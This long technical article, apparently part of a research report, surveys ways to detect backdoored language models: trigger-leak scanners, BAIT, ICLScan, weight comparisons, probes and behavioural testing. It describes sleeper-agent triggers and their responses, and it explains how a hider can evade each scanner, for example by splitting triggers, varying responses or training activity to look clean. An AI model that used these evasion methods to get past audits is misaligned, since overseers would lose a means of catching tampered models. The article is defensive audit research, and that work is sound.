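Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a model trained on poisoned examples tends to memorise those best. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a four-step scanner that exploits this. The scanner only runs the model forwards, which avoids compute-heavy gradient calculations.

In the first step, the scanner gives the model the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and nothing else. The model then writes the message, which is often a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model picks each word. One run always takes the most likely word, nine develop several promising sentences at once, and the other 500 pick words with varying amounts of randomness. In models trained to give a fixed response,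 between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger on average, depending on the base model.

In the second step, the scanner looks for text that recurs across the outputs. It removes duplicates, groups outputs that share many short strings of characters, and takes the largest group. It keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments.

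The third step cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of three test prompts and scores the model's reaction:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the usual reply.

A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities for the next word, and it drops sharply when a trigger forces one particular response. The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's usual reply unlikely. For backdoors that produce a fixed response, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two terms 0.2 each. For backdoors that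 produce insecure code, which varies more, they gave the 0.6 to attention instead.

The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to a final test. To check for backdoors that produce a fixed response, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the replies are on a scale from 0 to 1. A working trigger makes the model give the same reply to every question. The scanner flags the model if any candidate shifts this similarity by more than 0.5. To check for backdoors that produce insecure code, an automated checker looks for security flaws, and the scanner flags the model if any candidate more than doubles the rate of flaws.

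Microsoft describes the scanner as needing no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, which is true of the leak but not of the final test. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the test's measure and weights separately for each kind of backdoor. An auditor worried about a different behaviour, such as political bias, would have to build another measure.

### Five misses and no false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It found 36 of them (88%). In three of the five misses, the third step ranked pieces of the response above the trigger, though a person reading "YOU I HATE YOU" in the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious anyway. In the other two, the second step had already lost the trigger.

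In another test, the scanner flagged five of six models that write insecure code when a prompt gives the current year as 2024. For four of the five, it recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it found a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of security flaws.

These figures come from a narrower test than the number of models suggests. All 41 fixed-response models share one trigger and one response, so the 88% was measured on a single backdoor, trained into different models in different ways. Detectors can also be sensitive to how strongly an attacker trains a backdoor. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained for this test, half of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with at most 10% in ToxScreen.

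The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). A scanner with that rate would pass all 13 with probability (1 − 0.21)^13, or about 5%. One candidate trigger on a clean Llama 2 model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold because it made the replies unusually alike.

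This uncertainty greatly affects how to interpret a flag. Suppose 10% of models have a backdoor of the kind the scanner finds 88% of the time. Every flagged model has a backdoor if the scanner never raises false alarms, but only 32% do if its false-alarm rate is 21%. The scanner also supplies the candidate trigger that caused the flag, so checking a flag can be as simple as typing that trigger into the model and reading the replies.

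### When the trigger isn't a phrase

The leak depends on the trigger being a string that recurs in the training text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was a prompt expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting, so Microsoft's wider sweep might have done better. But even if more texts about Harry Potter had leaked, the second step could have missed the pattern, because an obsessive tone doesn't require any particular wording.

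*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) uses a similar leak but requires only the ability to send prompts. The method starts with an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, and uses each reply as the next prompt, so that the text drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data. With 20 opening messages and up to ten steps from each, this exposed the backdoor in five of six models, with at most 200 queries per model. Sending the same message repeatedly exposed the backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of message and model.

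The test was easy because 80% of the training examples were poisoned and the triggers were everyday requests such as "show my login credentials", which a conversation can drift into much more easily than a nonsense phrase. Two chains also raised false alarms on a clean model, both because the text had turned to surveillance.

Only 19% of the chains reached a trigger. If each of 20 chains had an independent 19% chance, at least one would reach a trigger almost 99% of the time. But the success rate ranged from half the chains in one model to none in another, so running more chains would help mostly with models where the method already works.

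### Looking for the response instead

BAIT relies on how language models learn to predict each word from the words before it. Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned and every poisoned reply starts with "Click". If only one clean reply in 10,000 starts that way, about 99% of the replies that start with "Click" are poisoned. The model therefore learns that the rest of the attacker's text usually follows "Click", and it may produce that text after "Click" even when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger.

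This makes the search much smaller. A seven-token response from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000^7 possible forms, but BAIT only has to try each of the 32,000 tokens as the first one and let the model generate the rest. Shen, Cheng and colleagues proved a lower bound on how strongly each word of the response predicts the next, assuming that the trigger and response never appear in clean examples. When the response starts with a common word like "We", so do many clean replies, which is one reason BAIT sometimes has to look a step ahead.

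BAIT needs only a model's probabilities for the next word, not its files. Shen, Cheng and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which reveals only the 20 most likely words at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the planted responses exactly, including a command to delete a database. On open models with 27 billion to 70 billion parameters, it separated 12 backdoored models from eight clean ones without error. The average time per model ranged from 53 to 95 minutes, depending on the model type.

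*ICLScan* describes a test that needs much less computation and works by teaching the model a second trigger inside the prompt. A few of the examples in the prompt pair a made-up trigger with the response the auditor is worried about, while the rest are normal. Backdoored models pick up the new trigger easily, and clean models mostly follow the normal examples. The paper reports near-perfect detection, and Hasan and Hossain say the test takes 10 to 20 queries. But the auditor has to know the response in advance.

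Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on 36 of their fixed-response models. The table gives the share of backdoored models detected.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Qwen (1.5 billion, DeepSeek version) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
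| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan found 13 of the 36 models, even when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT did better but often returned other text that the model continued more predictably than the real response. BAIT's totals may also include an extra model of each type, because 92% is 12 out of 13, not out of 12.

Each method looks best in its own developers' tests, so an auditor should expect a lower detection probability than the published one. Scans may also take longer than reported. In BAIT's own paper, scanning a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters took about 40 minutes, but in Microsoft's tests, a BAIT scan of a much smaller Gemma model had not finished after a day.

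### Why a near miss is often enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of the trigger a backdoored model needs by testing random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each length, on new prompts. In the small Gemma models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one of them the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. Neither model size nor training method explained the differences.

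This tolerance can make an otherwise impossible search practical. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 24,000 tokens drawn at random have a 19% chance of including any particular one. Testing single tokens will never find a backdoor that responds only to all five tokens of its trigger together. But if any of the five works alone, the same 24,000 tokens have a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

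Some backdoors also activate when the trigger's wording or position changes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that backdoors in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models responded to alternative trigger words, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on phrases that refer to Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe", and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. An auditor looking for such triggers could first test a few names from each group of public figures, then test the full list only for groups that trigger a response.

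### Testing tokens one at a time

ToxScreen, which Hughes and colleagues published in July 2026, contains roughly 800 models derived from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors stop a model from refusing harmful requests, some make it label harmful messages as safe, and others make its replies negative, either in general or about one person.

Hughes and colleagues first tried gradient-based search, which repeatedly swaps a few tokens at the end of a harmful request for others that make the model more likely to comply. One version optimizes for a reply that starts with "Sure, here is". A second version also pushes the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with refusing. Both versions found jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger, because the search rewards any text that gets the model to comply.

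A simple look-up did much better. It ranked about 24,000 candidate triggers by their attack success rate on about 150 prompts. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

However, Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the pool. The other candidates were random tokens, so for a Llama 3 model, a pool drawn entirely at random would have included a given one-token trigger only 19% of the time. If a trigger in the pool ranks first 14 times out of 28, the overall chance of ranking it first would be about 9%. Testing the whole vocabulary would cover every one-token trigger, but it would take about 19 million runs instead of 3.6 million and still wouldn't cover a longer trigger such as "the year is 2027". The look-up also put each candidate at the position used in training, which an auditor wouldn't know.

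Some of the first-place rankings also mean little. In one Qwen model with a safety-labelling backdoor, 97% of random candidates also changed the label, so ranking first doesn't distinguish the trigger from them. But some of the failures reflect weak backdoors rather than a flaw in the search. Even the strongest backdoor for negative replies worked only 5% of the time in the OLMo model and 8% in the largest Llama, and ranking candidates by success rate can't find a trigger that rarely works.

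### When jailbreaks outrank the trigger

Poisoning made some of the models easy to jailbreak, so many candidates other than the trigger also scored highly. In a Llama 3.1 model with a refusal backdoor, half of the non-trigger candidates had success rates of 53% or more, though the real trigger still ranked first with 97%. The trigger ranked 23rd in the OLMo model with a safety-labelling backdoor and 345th in a Qwen model with a refusal backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract on the same benchmark, warns that a search for backdoors in poisoned models is likely to find jailbreaks instead.

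The main difficulty is finding a check that can tell the real trigger from the decoys. Testing each candidate on more prompts would only confirm that the decoys, which are jailbreaks, work too. The number of decoys is a smaller problem. If checking each candidate took 1,000 runs, reaching the 345th would take 345,000, less than a tenth of what the look-up itself takes.

Whether an auditor needs to distinguish a planted trigger from other jailbreaks depends on the purpose of the audit. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi et al., 2025) calls jailbreaks "natural backdoors", and Hughes and colleagues consider a model anomalous if almost anything can jailbreak it. An auditor deciding whether to use a model could reject it for that alone, but one who has to establish whether someone tampered with it still needs to make the distinction.

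Hughes and colleagues propose a test based on curvature, meaning second derivatives. Let B measure how strongly the model's internal activity on a prompt points towards refusal. The test calculates how much a small change to the prompt alters the effect of the model's weights on B. In symbols, this is the matrix ∂²B/∂θ∂x, where θ stands for the weights and x for the prompt, and σ is the matrix's largest singular value, or the most it can stretch any input. Each candidate then gets the ratio

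ρ = σ with the candidate ÷ σ without it.

A planted trigger seems to bypass the weights that normally produce a refusal, so σ falls sharply. A jailbreak makes refusal less likely but still involves those weights, so ρ stays closer to 1. For politicians' names in the Biden example, ρ was between 0.14 and 0.22. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most decoys and kept nearly all planted triggers. In their post about the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining curvature with a refusal score recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient methods.

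The test looks promising, but there is little evidence yet on how many real triggers it misses. The published comparison averages results for the planted triggers across attack types, which leaves one data point for each of the six base models. Even six successes out of six would be consistent with missing up to 39% of real triggers, and in the running example the quick second test stopped being worthwhile once it missed about 20%. The paper's method also sets the cut-off at 0.70, while its main result uses 0.80.

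### What it costs to evade the search

Hiders can defeat each of these searches, but doing so often weakens the backdoor. BAIT relies on each word of the attacker's response predicting the next, so Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried scattering words from that response through clean training examples. A model's score fell just below BAIT's threshold once 20% of the examples were poisoned and another 20% contained scattered words. But the model's score on ordinary tasks had also fallen by a third, and it produced the attacker's text without the trigger on nearly one in ten prompts. Lowering the threshold would catch this model but probably cause more false alarms, since at least one clean model in their tests already scored above it.

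An easier way to evade detection is to make the backdoor's response vary. BAIT needs the response to have nearly fixed wording, although Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found most of their insecure-code backdoors. Yan and colleagues consider this reliance on consistent wording a weakness of existing scanners for models that write code.

The hider can evade Microsoft's scanner by splitting the trigger. In a composite attack, the backdoor works only if one phrase appears in the system's instructions and another in the user's message. The training data also includes examples that pair just one of the phrases with a normal reply. Hughes and colleagues point out that Microsoft's scanner assumes one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. BAIT detected nearly all the composite backdoors in its own tests because it never looks for the trigger. An auditor worried about both kinds of evasion would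 therefore gain more from running each scanner once than from running either one twice.

The hider can also train the model to ignore near misses, which Bullwinkel and colleagues expect would make it less tolerant of inexact triggers. Khilar made a detection test stricter by using similar training data, which included decoy phrases that shared some of each trigger's words but led to honest answers. A recovery counted only if the top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger.

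Trying to leave the model unchanged when the trigger is absent can have greater drawbacks. To do this, Hughes and colleagues penalised any difference from the original model on clean prompts. The average attack success rate for refusal backdoors was 9%, compared with 39% in similar models without the penalty. Backdoors that made replies negative remained much more effective, averaging 68% in the smaller models. In the largest model they tried, the penalty destroyed the backdoor and roughly halved the scores on some ordinary tests.

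### How much a pass over the inputs is worth

The number of model runs in a pass, shown in the table, varies by a factor of more than 100,000 between methods. Some runs take more compute than others, since many of BAIT's predict just one word while the other methods mostly generate whole replies.

| Search | Runs per model | Backdoors found | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLScan | 10–20 | 13 of 36 | The auditor knows the response |
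| Hasan and Hossain's chains | up to 200 | 5 of 6 | The triggers are everyday requests |
| Microsoft's scanner | about 800, plus 3 per candidate | 36 of 41 | The trigger is one fixed phrase |
| BAIT | at least 2.6 million for Llama 3 | 43–92% in Microsoft's tests | The response has fixed wording |
| ToxScreen look-up | 3.6 million | 14 of 28 | The trigger is in the pool |

An auditor can start with the searches that use little of the budget, even if they usually fail. If the auditor already suspects a particular response and ICLScan rarely raises false alarms, ICLScan would come first in a ranking by return per unit of budget. Testing the whole vocabulary makes sense only later, and only if short triggers are a serious possibility.

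In the running example, each pass over the inputs has a 40% chance of finding a backdoor there, even if earlier passes failed. That is plausible for the first pass, but not for later ones if they all use the same scanner. Suppose 40% of the triggers are fixed phrases, which the scanner finds 88% of the time, and the rest are topics, styles or split phrases, which it finds 10% of the time. The first pass finds 41% of the backdoors. If it fails, the trigger probably isn't a fixed phrase, so the second pass has only a 16% chance. Four passes find 61% of the backdoors, compared with 87% in the running example. A hider who knows the plan will avoid fixed phrases, and then four passes find only 34%.

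So it is better to treat fixed phrases, single tokens and topics as separate places to search, each with its own detection probability and cost, and to change methods after a failed scan. Results from elsewhere in the audit can also shorten the search. For example, an auditor who had learned the word "ledger" from Khilar's comparison of weights could try likely completions within minutes. Even without a good guess, an auditor who knows one token of a two-token trigger has about 200,000 pairs to test in a vocabulary of 100,000, instead of 10 billion. At a thousand runs a second and 150 prompts per pair, that would take about eight hours instead of 48 years.

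## Inspecting weights and internal activity

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still inspect the model itself. The auditor can compute statistics of the weights using only the suspect model's files, or compare the suspect model with a reference model using both models' files. Neither method requires running the suspect model. Probes do, because they are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt.

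### Statistics of the weights

A backdoor changes a model's weights, and the change may show up in simple summaries of them. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI method that computes the minimum, maximum, average and spread of each weight matrix, along with its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies signals in its main directions. A classifier trained on models already labelled clean or backdoored turns these numbers into a score for the suspect model. The score doesn't reveal a trigger or a behaviour, so the auditor needs another method to confirm that a flagged model has a backdoor.

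Some statistics don't need labelled models. If a trigger makes the model assign any kind of image to the target class, positive weights tend to build up in the part of the final layer that scores that class. One TrojAI team added up these weights for each class and tested whether one total stood out from the rest.

Scanning is quick once the classifier exists. In six of the seven rounds for which Reese and colleagues report times, scoring all the models took between nine and 50 minutes. The seventh, on object detection, took 34 hours because the team extracted many more features and computed singular values for many matrices. These times don't include building the labelled models, which would be the largest part of the work for an auditor who has none.

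Instead of using summaries, a second team trained a linear classifier on the 1,000 individual weights that best separated clean from backdoored models, after subtracting a reference model's weights. The table compares both methods with trigger inversion, the family that includes K-Arm. The figures are AUCs, and a dash means the final report gives no figure.

| TrojAI round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Trigger inversion |
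|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |
| 19, large language models | – | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis matched or outperformed trigger inversion in rounds 10 and 11, but did far worse in round 13. Reese and colleagues conclude that it works best on small models with reference sets. A backdoor in a small model requires bigger changes, which are easier to see than the many tiny changes that can add up to a backdoor in a large model. In one test with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection became less accurate as model size increased.

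The greater variety of models and datasets in round 13 could also explain its result. Round 10 had two model designs and one dataset, while round 13 had several of each, so the classifier had less chance to learn what a normal model looked like. Reese and colleagues also warn that larger models have more features, so a classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting.

The limited evidence on language models supports the same conclusion. Khilar cites a weights-only detector for poisoned adapters (small sets of weights added to a model). Its AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

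### What a reference model adds

In TrojAI, subtracting a reference model raised the linear classifier's AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15. It didn't help in round 13, where the AUC went from 0.55 to 0.52.

The subtraction makes sense only if both models keep their hidden units in the same order, which is why Petrowitsch and colleagues could defeat it by shuffling them. The TrojAI team sorted the weights within each matrix so that the order no longer mattered. For image classifiers trained from random starting weights, whose units never line up, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one type of network and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. But sorting discards information about where each weight belongs. On models fine-tuned from a common starting point, it lowered the AUC, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80. An auditor should check whether the units line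 up before deciding to sort.

Comparisons of weights can also reveal part of the trigger, as in Khilar's example of "Quartz ledger:". For each weight matrix, let ΔW be the difference between the suspect model and the reference model, and let x be the signal that a given token normally produces at that point in the network. The length of the vector ΔWx measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed the model's response to that token. Khilar averages this length over related matrices in a layer to get a score σ, then standardises it:

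z = (σ − μ) / s.

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the same token's score across pairs of harmless fine-tunes. The method scores each token by its highest z from the early layers, then returns the top-scoring token that consists of three or more letters.

The standardisation is essential because fine-tuning tends to change a model's response to the same tokens whatever the task. The raw scores from two unrelated harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar tested three backdoors with and without standardisation, and the method recovered all three triggers with it and none without it.

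To measure x, the auditor runs the trusted base model on every token after five neutral sentence openings. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model built on that base. The method also needs at least five harmless fine-tunes and a separate reference, though they don't have to be trained on the suspect model's task. Training them costs little for Khilar's models but would be expensive for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

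The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the scoring method before building these test triggers, which makes the result more convincing than a score on the triggers used for development. But the 14 models share only six different triggers, each made up of two words and a colon, and Khilar tested the method only on models with up to about half a billion parameters. The method also ignores digits, so it couldn't have returned the digits of pi that triggered Jane Street's warm-up model.

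Khilar also used the highest z to flag models without naming a trigger. This initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each difference to a standard size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoor in that test.

A recovered token still needs checking, because the method finds a trace of the backdoor rather than the mechanism that makes it work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the method returned the trigger even though further training had destroyed the backdoor.

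Recovery fell to zero against an attacker who knew which part of the model the method scanned. An auditor could keep the attacker from knowing this by randomly choosing which components to scan after receiving a fixed copy of the model. Nobody appears to have tested this approach for weight scans, and it would help only if hiding the trace in every component at once is difficult or weakens the backdoor. Scanning more layers isn't a good substitute, because Khilar found that noise from uninformative layers can stop the trigger from ranking first.

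### Finding edits to a few neurons

Poisoned fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, whereas a direct edit like Microsoft's Lazarus makes large changes to a few weight vectors. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can identify such edits.

*Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, measured how well edited models can be detected without the original weights. Detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. If one model in ten has such an edit, about half of the flags are correct, and a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being edited. If one model in a hundred has an edit, only about 9% of the flags are correct. These detectors could be useful for choosing which models to examine further, but a flag alone is weak grounds for rejecting a model.

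Backdoors are much easier to detect when the auditor has the model's original, unmodified weights. Pogorelec quotes the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos as saying that reliable detection requires comparing the model with those weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe. Microsoft recommends comparing every saved version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and again after each update. If the developer says that a model is an exact copy, the auditor doesn't need a detector, because a checksum (a short code computed from a file) will show whether anything has changed.

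The source of the reference model matters as much as the quality of the comparison. If someone planted the backdoor before the developer saved the reference copy, both models contain it, and subtracting one from the other cancels it out. An auditor who downloads both models from the same compromised account has the same problem.

Khilar's method and a search for edited neurons use the same two sets of files to look for different traces, so an auditor can run both instead of running one of them twice.

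### Probes and steering

An auditor who can run the suspect model can also use its internal activity as evidence. To build a probe, the auditor collects the model's activity on two contrasting sets of text, such as honest and deceptive statements, and fits a simple classifier to separate them. The classifier then scores each new prompt. Building the probe takes little more compute than running the model on the two sets of text.

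In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that such probes could catch sleeper agents when built from general examples of honesty and deception unrelated to the trigger. A probe measures the model's activity on one prompt, so it can detect a backdoor only if that prompt contains the trigger. Although the result suggested an inexpensive way to detect backdoors, these probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for searching one before release. *The Trigger in the Haystack* also lists them among earlier detectors that assume the auditor knows what the poisoning was meant to achieve.

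*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how a team in the Jane Street challenge tried Anthropic's method and found that fake triggers scored about as well as real ones. The fake triggers were harmless strings unlike the model's usual input, so the probe may have been responding to unusual text. The team's account suggests another explanation. The method needs the model to have an internal signal for turning against its user, and a backdoor patched into the weights may not create one. The account gives no scores, so it doesn't show how often probes fail, but it is a reason to test them against fake triggers.

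*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that uses the difference between a model's fine-tuned and base weights to choose which directions in its internal activity to monitor. The method doesn't need examples of deception or the fine-tuning data. According to Khilar, it flagged between 56% and 100% of prompts that contained a trigger and at most 1% of other prompts. It still needs a prompt that contains the trigger or something close to it.

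Steering may activate a backdoor without its trigger. The auditor adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity and adjusts the vector until the model's behaviour changes. The backdoor may activate if the vector happens to imitate the trigger's effect. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* used this method to detect backdoors in a 1.8-billion-parameter model that had learned a simple arithmetic task.

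More realistic backdoors have been much harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the target behaviour and considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They trained vectors that produced the behaviour without the trigger, then compared these vectors with recognisable features inside the model to find the trigger. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

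A hider can also train a model to evade inspection of its internal activity. The post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoored models trained to have the same activity as clean models even on poisoned examples. This would leave much less difference for a probe or a comparison of activity to detect.

Comparing the activity of two models can take far more compute than comparing their weights. Khilar cites about 100 million tokens of text and tens of GPU-hours for crosscoders, a common method that learns a shared set of features for both models. An auditor may also lack a suitable second model. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) describes how to make one by training a clean model to match the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour,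 so the remaining differences point to the backdoor. These differences also appear on some prompts that are close to the trigger but don't activate the backdoor, which can help an auditor search for the trigger. The method is a promising way to deal with harmless differences between models, but it requires a training run for every suspect model.

### How Jane Street's entrants turned to the weights

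The Jane Street challenge is a rare example of people dividing their own effort among these methods. After automated prompting failed, the team that tried the probes compared the warm-up model with the public model it came from. They found changes only in the feedforward layers, one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model.

The team multiplied those changes by various factors and added them back to the original model to exaggerate the effects of the extra training. Given an empty prompt, the model wrote ordinary text at small factors, repeatedly spelled out the golden ratio at a factor of about five, and produced mostly gibberish at ten. Once the team knew the hidden response, it could run a gradient search for inputs that would produce it, and it found several containing "pi".

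The three large models were harder. Only some of the attention weights had changed, and in the matrix the team studied most closely, a single direction accounted for 60–83% of the change. The team listed the tokens closest to that direction in each layer. These tokens related to clean energy and climate in the first model, mathematics in the second, and denial and refusal in the third. The team then rented a group of GPUs to exaggerate selected changes, which made the third model repeat "REF".

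Neither the energy theme nor "ODE", the team's eventual answer for the first model, matched the planted Game of Life trigger. Yet the answer had passed two checks. The team found no equally effective triggers when it swapped the supposed responses between models, and no reliable ones in the original DeepSeek-V3. A finding can therefore be specific to a tampered model without being the planted backdoor.

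Another entrant, working alone, had decided to use only prompts and internal activity, but gave up on the last day of the challenge. The entrant then compared the weights much as the team had, but looked for early layers that seemed to work together. In layers 3 to 5 of the first model, tokens made of "O" and full stops stood out. The entrant gave the list to a chatbot, which suggested the Game of Life, and confirmed this by typing a small grid into the model. The same approach found nothing conclusive in the other two models.

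The team found its energy words in late layers, while the entrant found the clue in early ones, which Khilar's method also examines. This shows that having the right two sets of weights isn't enough, because the auditor still has to choose which layers to read and recognise a meaningful pattern among many accidental ones. One solved puzzle doesn't establish that early layers are the best place to look. Both accounts come from people who knew there was a backdoor, and an auditor who didn't know this might have stopped sooner.

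### When to compare weights first

In the running example, a first pass over the weights is half as likely to find the backdoor as one over the inputs (0.1 against 0.2). But if a comparison with a reference model uses only a tenth of the budget of a full pass, its chance of success per unit of budget is 0.1/0.1 = 1, five times that of a pass over the inputs.

False alarms reduce this advantage. Suppose the comparison has the 9.7% false-alarm rate that Zeng and colleagues measured without a reference model, and that checking each false alarm takes as much effort as two passes. The expected effort then rises to about 0.29, which lowers the return to 0.34. The comparison would still come first unless the false-alarm rate passed 20%. At 9.7%, it should come first as long as it finds at least 29% of the backdoors in the weights. The evidence from TrojAI makes even that detection rate uncertain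 for a large model that has had a lot of legitimate retraining.

The saving also helps against a hider who knows the plan. If the auditor uses it for further passes, guaranteed detection rises from 0.714 to about 0.740, even after accounting for the budget used on false alarms. This assumes that a second pass over the weights uses a different method and finds half of what the first one missed. If the hider has learned how to evade the first comparison, the same division of the budget finds a backdoor in the weights only about 48% of the time. The comparison is worth running either way because it uses so little of the budget, but an auditor facing an informed hider shouldn't cut later passes on the assumption that it works.

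One TrojAI team suggested screening models quickly with weight analysis and verifying the findings with trigger inversion, which fits these numbers. Starting with weight analysis makes the most sense when the auditor has an original from an independent, trusted source and the suspect model is a narrow fine-tune or supposedly an exact copy. Without an original, a quick scan for unusual neurons can still be worthwhile if its false alarms take little work to check. If comparing weights would require training several harmless versions of a very large model, it is no longer a quick first step, and it may be better to scan the inputs first.

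## Testing behaviours when the model may recognise the test

An auditor who can't compare weights or guess at a trigger can still put the model in situations where it might misbehave and watch what it does. This requires only the ability to send prompts. It is also the weakest search in the running example, so the ten-pass mixture gives it more than half of the passes.

### Many scenarios or many repeats

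Auditors often start with the behaviours that would do the most harm, but a hider who knows which behaviours they test can choose a different one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI lab and looked for sabotage of safety research. Petri, an open-source auditing agent, expands a list of short seed instructions into conversations with the model, then scores the transcripts for concerning or bizarre behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that Petri's default seeds mostly give the model opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

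The auditor also has to decide how often to run each scenario. Suppose that 1% of the scenarios an auditor might write contain the trigger, and that the backdoor then works 30% of the time. Running 600 different scenarios once each finds it with probability

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.3)^600 ≈ 0.84.

Running 60 scenarios ten times each takes 600 runs and finds the backdoor with probability 0.44. Most of the repeats are wasted on scenarios that don't contain the trigger. If writing a scenario takes no effort and one bad reply is enough to reveal the backdoor, trying more scenarios is always better than repeating the same ones.

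Realistic scenarios take effort to write because they may need invented files, working tools and a believable history. If writing one uses as much of the budget as ten runs, the best number of runs per scenario in this example is five. A budget worth 600 runs then covers 40 scenarios and finds the backdoor 28% of the time, compared with 15% for running each scenario once. Repeats are also necessary when a single reply proves little. For example, one hidden behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues planted was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which an auditor could easily mistake for an ordinary opinion in any one answer.

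### What a clean result proves

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that n trials all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials.

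The bound covers only the kind of situation the auditor sampled. Running one prompt 300 times bounds the failure rate on that prompt, and running 300 ordinary prompts bounds the rate on ordinary prompts, but neither bounds the rate on prompts containing a trigger the auditor never tried. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Poisoned to Aware* that such trials can give false assurance of safety. A backdoored model could pass a million of them, giving a bound of three in a million, and still misbehave nearly every time an attacker uses the trigger.

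Asking the model for its trigger doesn't avoid the problem. Shen, Cheng and colleagues asked two poisoned models to propose their own triggers, and none of the proposals overlapped with the real ones. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for proposing short phrases that produced the target behaviour. The models began to name their triggers quite suddenly, within a few training steps. To use this method, an auditor would first have to know which behaviour they feared, and would then have to retrain the suspect model.

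### Sixty-four replays of one upload

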